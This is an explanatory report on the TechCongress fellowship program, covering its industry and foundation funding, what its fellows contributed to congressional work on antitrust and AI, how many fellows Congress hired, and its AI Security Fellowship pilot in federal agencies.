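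TechCongress has made one exception, in a one-time 2024 program for federal agencies rather than Congress. The program, described in TechCongress' *AI Safety Fellowship*, sought people with significant AI expertise and "strong socio-technical perspectives", meaning an interest in how technology and society affect each other. It aimed partly to address AI's "present risks and potential harms". That wording arguably leans toward one side of the dispute over which AI risks deserve attention, though TechCongress takes no policy positions.

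The main fellowship has since started recruiting some specialists, but not in AI. The first specialties, which TechCongress (2025) calls "verticals", were digital service delivery, climate technology, criminal justice and space science. TechCongress dropped criminal justice and space science for 2027. Because only one or two places are involved, the verticals loosen the preference for generalists only a little, and they don't reverse Moore's view of applicants who want to work only on AI.

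Avoiding single-issue applicants may make fellows less likely to bring an agenda, but they can still end up working on contested AI issues, including ones in which a donor has an interest. The subjects TechCongress lists for its 2026 class include AI and export controls, the issue that later brought Horizon more criticism.

### A public expert or a lobbyist

Stretton compares fellows with experts on the public payroll. A fellow looks worse in that comparison, because an outside organization pays the fellow and may have interests of its own. Moore compares fellows with the lobbyist he called in 2013, whose employer had a stake in the answer, and argues that a fellow can check what lobbyists tell the office. A TechCongress fellow paid with foundation money is clearly a better adviser than that lobbyist. The case is weaker for a fellow partly funded by AI companies, though that fellow at least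 works for the senator.

Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, considers fellowships a useful stopgap. TechCongress also called its AI Safety Fellowship a stopgap, and some of its funders don't want the main program to be permanent. The Siegel Family Endowment calls fellowships inefficient as a long-term model and prefers full-time staff jobs, while the Hewlett Foundation says TechCongress will have succeeded when Congress no longer needs it. A free fellow could delay that by giving an office less reason to pay for its own technologist.

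Paying experts from public funds wouldn't keep industry out. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a tech industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in 2026. They met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI rules. The group included aides to the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. A trip is a weaker tie than a year's pay, but these aides were on public salaries and industry still had access to them.

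The strength of Stretton's objection depends on what an office would do without the fellow. The objection is strong if the office would hire its own technologist. If the office would rely on a lobbyist, as Moore did, refusing the fellow would leave it more dependent on industry. Many offices would probably do neither and would ask committee staff or the Congressional Research Service instead. Those offices would be choosing between advice with fewer ties to private funders and a technologist working in the office.

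## What the fellows have done and how many Congress has kept

TechCongress judges itself mainly by what happens after the fellowship. Fellows are free to the offices that host them, so an office shows much more commitment when it hires its fellow with its own budget. *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, David Shorr's 2018 evaluation for the organization, described such hires as TechCongress's clearest form of success. Two senators had hired their fellows by then: Ron Wyden kept Chris Soghoian, and Brian Schatz kept Sunmin Kim.

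Fellows are meant to show offices what a technologist can do, so that the offices then create permanent jobs. The evidence about those jobs is better than the evidence about the fellows' work.

### The 2018 evaluation

Shorr interviewed ten fellows from the first three classes and seven of the senior aides who supervised them. Four of the aides worked for Democrats and three for Republicans. Seven of the fellows had written letters for members of Congress to send to agencies or companies. Six had staffed hearings, five had used meetings with lobbyists and other outside visitors, and only two had worked on bills.

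The number for bills is low partly because five of the ten fellows were still serving, and Shorr spoke to them in their third month. Letters are also much easier to learn to write. The fellows disagreed about what letters are worth. One said they shame the recipients into acting, while another thought an office that really cared about something should legislate.

The meetings matter most for Moore's argument. Fellows and supervisors both told Shorr how useful it was to have someone in the room who could tell when a visitor's technical claims didn't hold up, which is the help Moore had lacked in 2013.

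One of the fellows with the most policy experience doubted that technical knowledge was the most important factor, and credited the success to being "an activist more than a technologist". This fellow thought that thinking strategically and breaking problems into manageable pieces mattered more. If that's right, some offices might do as well with a good advocate who knows which engineer to call. But this fellow was also an engineer, so it's hard to say how an advocate without that training would have done. Another fellow worried about being overconfident outside his own field after disagreeing with two other fellows over an issue he knew well.

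Shorr's evaluation is a good guide to how fellows spent their time but weak evidence that Congress made better decisions because of them. He treated the program's success as evident and didn't set out to judge performance or look for weaknesses. He worked out the questions with Moore, spoke only to fellows and the offices that had hosted them, and put his advice on how TechCongress operates in a separate confidential report.

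### The antitrust report and the Altman hearing

TechCongress lists five main contributions by its fellows:

- helping organize the Senate hearing with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI
- helping draft the House antitrust report on large tech companies
- issuing the House Modernization Committee's recommendations
- managing the investigation into the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's allegations
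- driving the passage of a law against imports made with forced labor in Xinjiang

The list doesn't name the fellows.

The antitrust claim is mostly accurate. The House Judiciary Committee's *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020) examined Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, drawing on nearly 1.3 million documents and interviews with more than 240 market participants, former employees and others. It lists nine majority staff on the subcommittee: five lawyers, three aides and one "technologist", Anna Lenhart. The Federation of American Scientists' short biography *Anna Lenhart* confirms she was there as a TechCongress fellow.

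Lenhart had been a data scientist at IBM and came to Congress to work on automated decision systems. She told Hendrix (2023), in *An Exit Interview with a Hill Staffer*, that she realized much of the conduct the subcommittee was investigating involved such systems, for example when Amazon's software chose which seller's product to feature. She studied cloud computing, web browsers and the ways platforms collect data on competitors that depend on them, and read company documents late into the night. The report has chapters on cloud computing and browsers, but Lenhart doesn't say which passages she wrote, so the evidence that she helped investigate is stronger than the evidence that she helped draft the report.

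When her fellowship ended in January 2021, Lenhart joined the staff of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and built a technology portfolio from scratch. She left about two years later, "devastated" that the main antitrust and privacy bills had failed. Some of the reasons she gave for the failure have little to do with expertise. Voters rarely call their representatives about tech policy. New regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, while the 2022 climate law needed only 50 because it worked through tax incentives. The White House also never backed one particular bill.

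Lenhart did think Congress had been short of usable bill text earlier. When the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data broke in 2018, nobody had a well-discussed privacy bill ready. By 2022 there were several detailed bills, but none passed. Technical staff can probably help with drafting, but a technically sound bill can easily fail for other reasons.

The claim about the Altman hearing is harder to check. Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus of New York University (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Richard Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. TechCongress placed none of its ten January 2023 fellows with either senator or with the Judiciary Committee. A fellow from an earlier class, or a former fellow on the permanent staff, could have helped. So far, TechCongress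 is the only source for the claim, and there is no account of what the fellow did.

Moore told the Siegel Family Endowment that members of Congress had a "much more thoughtful exchange" with Haugen in 2021 and Altman in 2023 than with Mark Zuckerberg in 2018. He counted four technology hearings by the Senate Judiciary Committee in the two years before Zuckerberg appeared, compared with 11 already in the Congress that began in 2023. He attributed Congress's interest in regulating AI to the technologists in its offices.

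The obvious rival explanation is ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022 and put AI in the news. One supervisor Shorr interviewed thought news coverage drives the hiring of technologists, because politicians chase the news. Sarah West, in the AI Now Institute's *Congress is racing to regulate AI*, called the Altman hearing "chummy" and thought it showed how well Altman's private dinner with lawmakers had worked. Her criticism doesn't refute Moore, since lawmakers could have been both better informed and too friendly, but the tone of a hearing is poor evidence of what the fellows achieved.

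### AI work in the 2025 and 2026 classes

Eight of the 14 fellows placed in 2025 had AI in their portfolios, about the same share as in 2026. Fellows' work depends heavily on their host office, as two placements with the House Judiciary Committee show. Joe Putnik, a data scientist, joined the committee's Republican staff in 2025 and covered AI as it related to free speech, government oversight and antitrust, according to TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows*. Yalini Prabhakaran joined the Democratic staff in 2026 to work on AI, intellectual property, antitrust and surveillance. She had recently led work on responsible AI at GitHub, Microsoft's platform for software developers, according to TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows*.

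Hope Mango, a former Army officer and weapons analyst, works for the Republican majority on the House committee on competition with China. She works on AI, semiconductors, quantum technology and robotics.

These descriptions list the subjects the fellows worked on. They show that both parties want help with AI, but not whether a fellow changed a bill or talked an office out of a bad idea.

### How many stay

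By December 2025, Congress had hired 35 of TechCongress's 130 fellows (27%) as regular staff. That included five of the 14 fellows in the 2025 class (36%) and 30 of the 116 in earlier classes (26%). The 2025 class is too small to show a trend, since one fewer hire would have lowered its rate to 29%.

Four of the five stayed with the office or committee that had hosted them. The fifth, Connor Sandagata, moved from Senator Mike Rounds's office to Senator Cynthia Lummis's, where he covers AI, export controls and permits for data centers.

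TechCongress says 35 alumni are now "serving as staffers", but the current number is probably lower. It got 35 by adding the five new hires to the 30 earlier fellows who had moved into staff jobs, and at least one fellow who had made that move, Lenhart, left Congress years ago. TechCongress doesn't publish how many still work there.

Kevin Kosar, who researches Congress, told Bordelon in 2023 that fellowships were "not really directly addressing the problem" because fellows leave within a year or two, before Congress can build expertise. The retention figures support his criticism for most fellows, since nearly three-quarters never became congressional staff.

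Moore largely agrees about the harm turnover does. He told the Siegel Family Endowment that a fellow who produces one unit of work in the first year can produce three in the second, nine in the third and 27 in the fourth. The numbers are surely illustrative, but by that count a fellow who leaves after one year does a fortieth of the work they would have done in four. Moore says this is why TechCongress stopped treating the fellowship as a "tour of duty" and began trying to move fellows into permanent jobs.

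The main obstacle to keeping fellows seems to be a lack of jobs. Moore told Bordelon that two-thirds of fellows wanted to stay in Congress and just under a third could, so more than half of those who wanted to stay had to leave. Fellows know what the work is like, so their wish to stay is somewhat better evidence than the application numbers that technologists would make careers in Congress. But the figure is Moore's own, and fellows who want to stay might not accept a particular salary.

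In 2023 Moore estimated that Congress needed about 60 technologists on staff to have one present whenever it discussed policy. Congress had just under 30 at the time, and TechCongress aimed to reach 60 by 2026. TechCongress hasn't published a newer count. Congress hired only 35 fellows in the program's first decade, and some have since left, so it has probably missed the target unless it found many technologists elsewhere.

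Some offices take one fellow after another. At least four hosted fellows in both 2025 and 2026, and by December 2025 only one of them, the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had hired its 2025 fellow. Sandagata left Rounds's office for a job with Lummis, and Rounds's office took another fellow to work on AI. The office may have had no money for a permanent job, or Sandagata may have preferred the one with Lummis. But offices that can keep getting free fellows could come to use them instead of hiring.

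Kosar sounded more favorable in 2026. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, he called privately funded fellowships broadly positive, especially if they persuade technically skilled people to stay in government. He still wondered why Congress didn't hire such people itself.

### What fellows would have done anyway

A retention rate doesn't show how many fellows would have ended up working in Congress without the program, because someone who gives up a technology job for a year on Capitol Hill already has an unusual interest in government. The natural comparison is with finalists who didn't become fellows.

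*How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?*, a study by Harvard's People Lab, made that comparison for four other programs, including Foster America and the Presidential Management Fellows Program. It used professional profiles to follow more than 2,000 applicants for up to 19 years. The researchers compared the change in fellows' employment with the change among finalists over the same period, which removes any difference between the two groups that stays constant over time.

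In the year after the program, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to work in government. The gap then shrank but was still significant eight years after the fellowship began. Finalists more often went into universities, consulting, law or other private work.

The study makes it more plausible that fellowships can change careers, but its 30-point figure can't be used to estimate TechCongress's effect. The study counted jobs anywhere in government, while TechCongress's 27% includes only jobs in Congress, and none of the four programs specializes in placing technologists there.

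The missing comparison probably matters less for the 35 hires than for TechCongress's other career figures. Moore estimated in 2021 that Congress had fewer than 20 technologists, so few unsuccessful finalists can have found jobs there another way, and most of the 35 probably owe their jobs to the fellowship. But TechCongress (2025) says that two-thirds of its alumni work in the public sector or for social causes, which many applicants to such a program would have done anyway.

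TechCongress could find out. It has interviewed finalists for more than a decade, and their later jobs are often easy to look up.

### Two one-time pilots

TechCongress has twice run a temporary program to persuade a government body to create permanent jobs. One, the Congressional Digital Service Fellowship, began in 2020, when the pandemic forced Congress to work remotely. The House later created and funded its own digital service, which TechCongress calls the first in a US legislature.

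By TechCongress's own test, this may be its best result, because the House now pays for the expertise. Moore's biography at Georgetown's McCourt School says the House service came about "as a result" of the fellowship. The timing fits, but that account comes from Moore's side, and the pandemic had made the need obvious. A digital service mostly improves how the House works rather than giving members the advice on legislation that Moore wanted in 2013.

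The AI Safety Fellowship, announced in 2024 and later renamed the AI Security Fellowship, offered $190,000 for a year in a federal agency, nearly twice what mid-career congressional fellows receive. TechCongress wanted to show agencies the value of permanent AI safety staff. It planned for fellows to start in August or September 2024 and help carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, with work such as assessing threats and advising on tests of AI models.

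TechCongress lists six AI Security Fellows under January 2025, the month President Trump revoked the order. One is at the Department of Energy. The other five are listed under the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models, although according to her biography, one of them is at the Department of Health and Human Services. The center was the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration changed its name and mission, according to a press report copied on Longterm Wiki.

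The fellows' work continued after the order ended. Ben Edelman, a computer scientist, leads the center's team on the security of AI agents, and Jason Liang works with AI developers to evaluate their systems for national security risks. TechCongress hasn't published whether any agency hired its fellow after the temporary program or created a permanent post, which was the purpose of the pilot.
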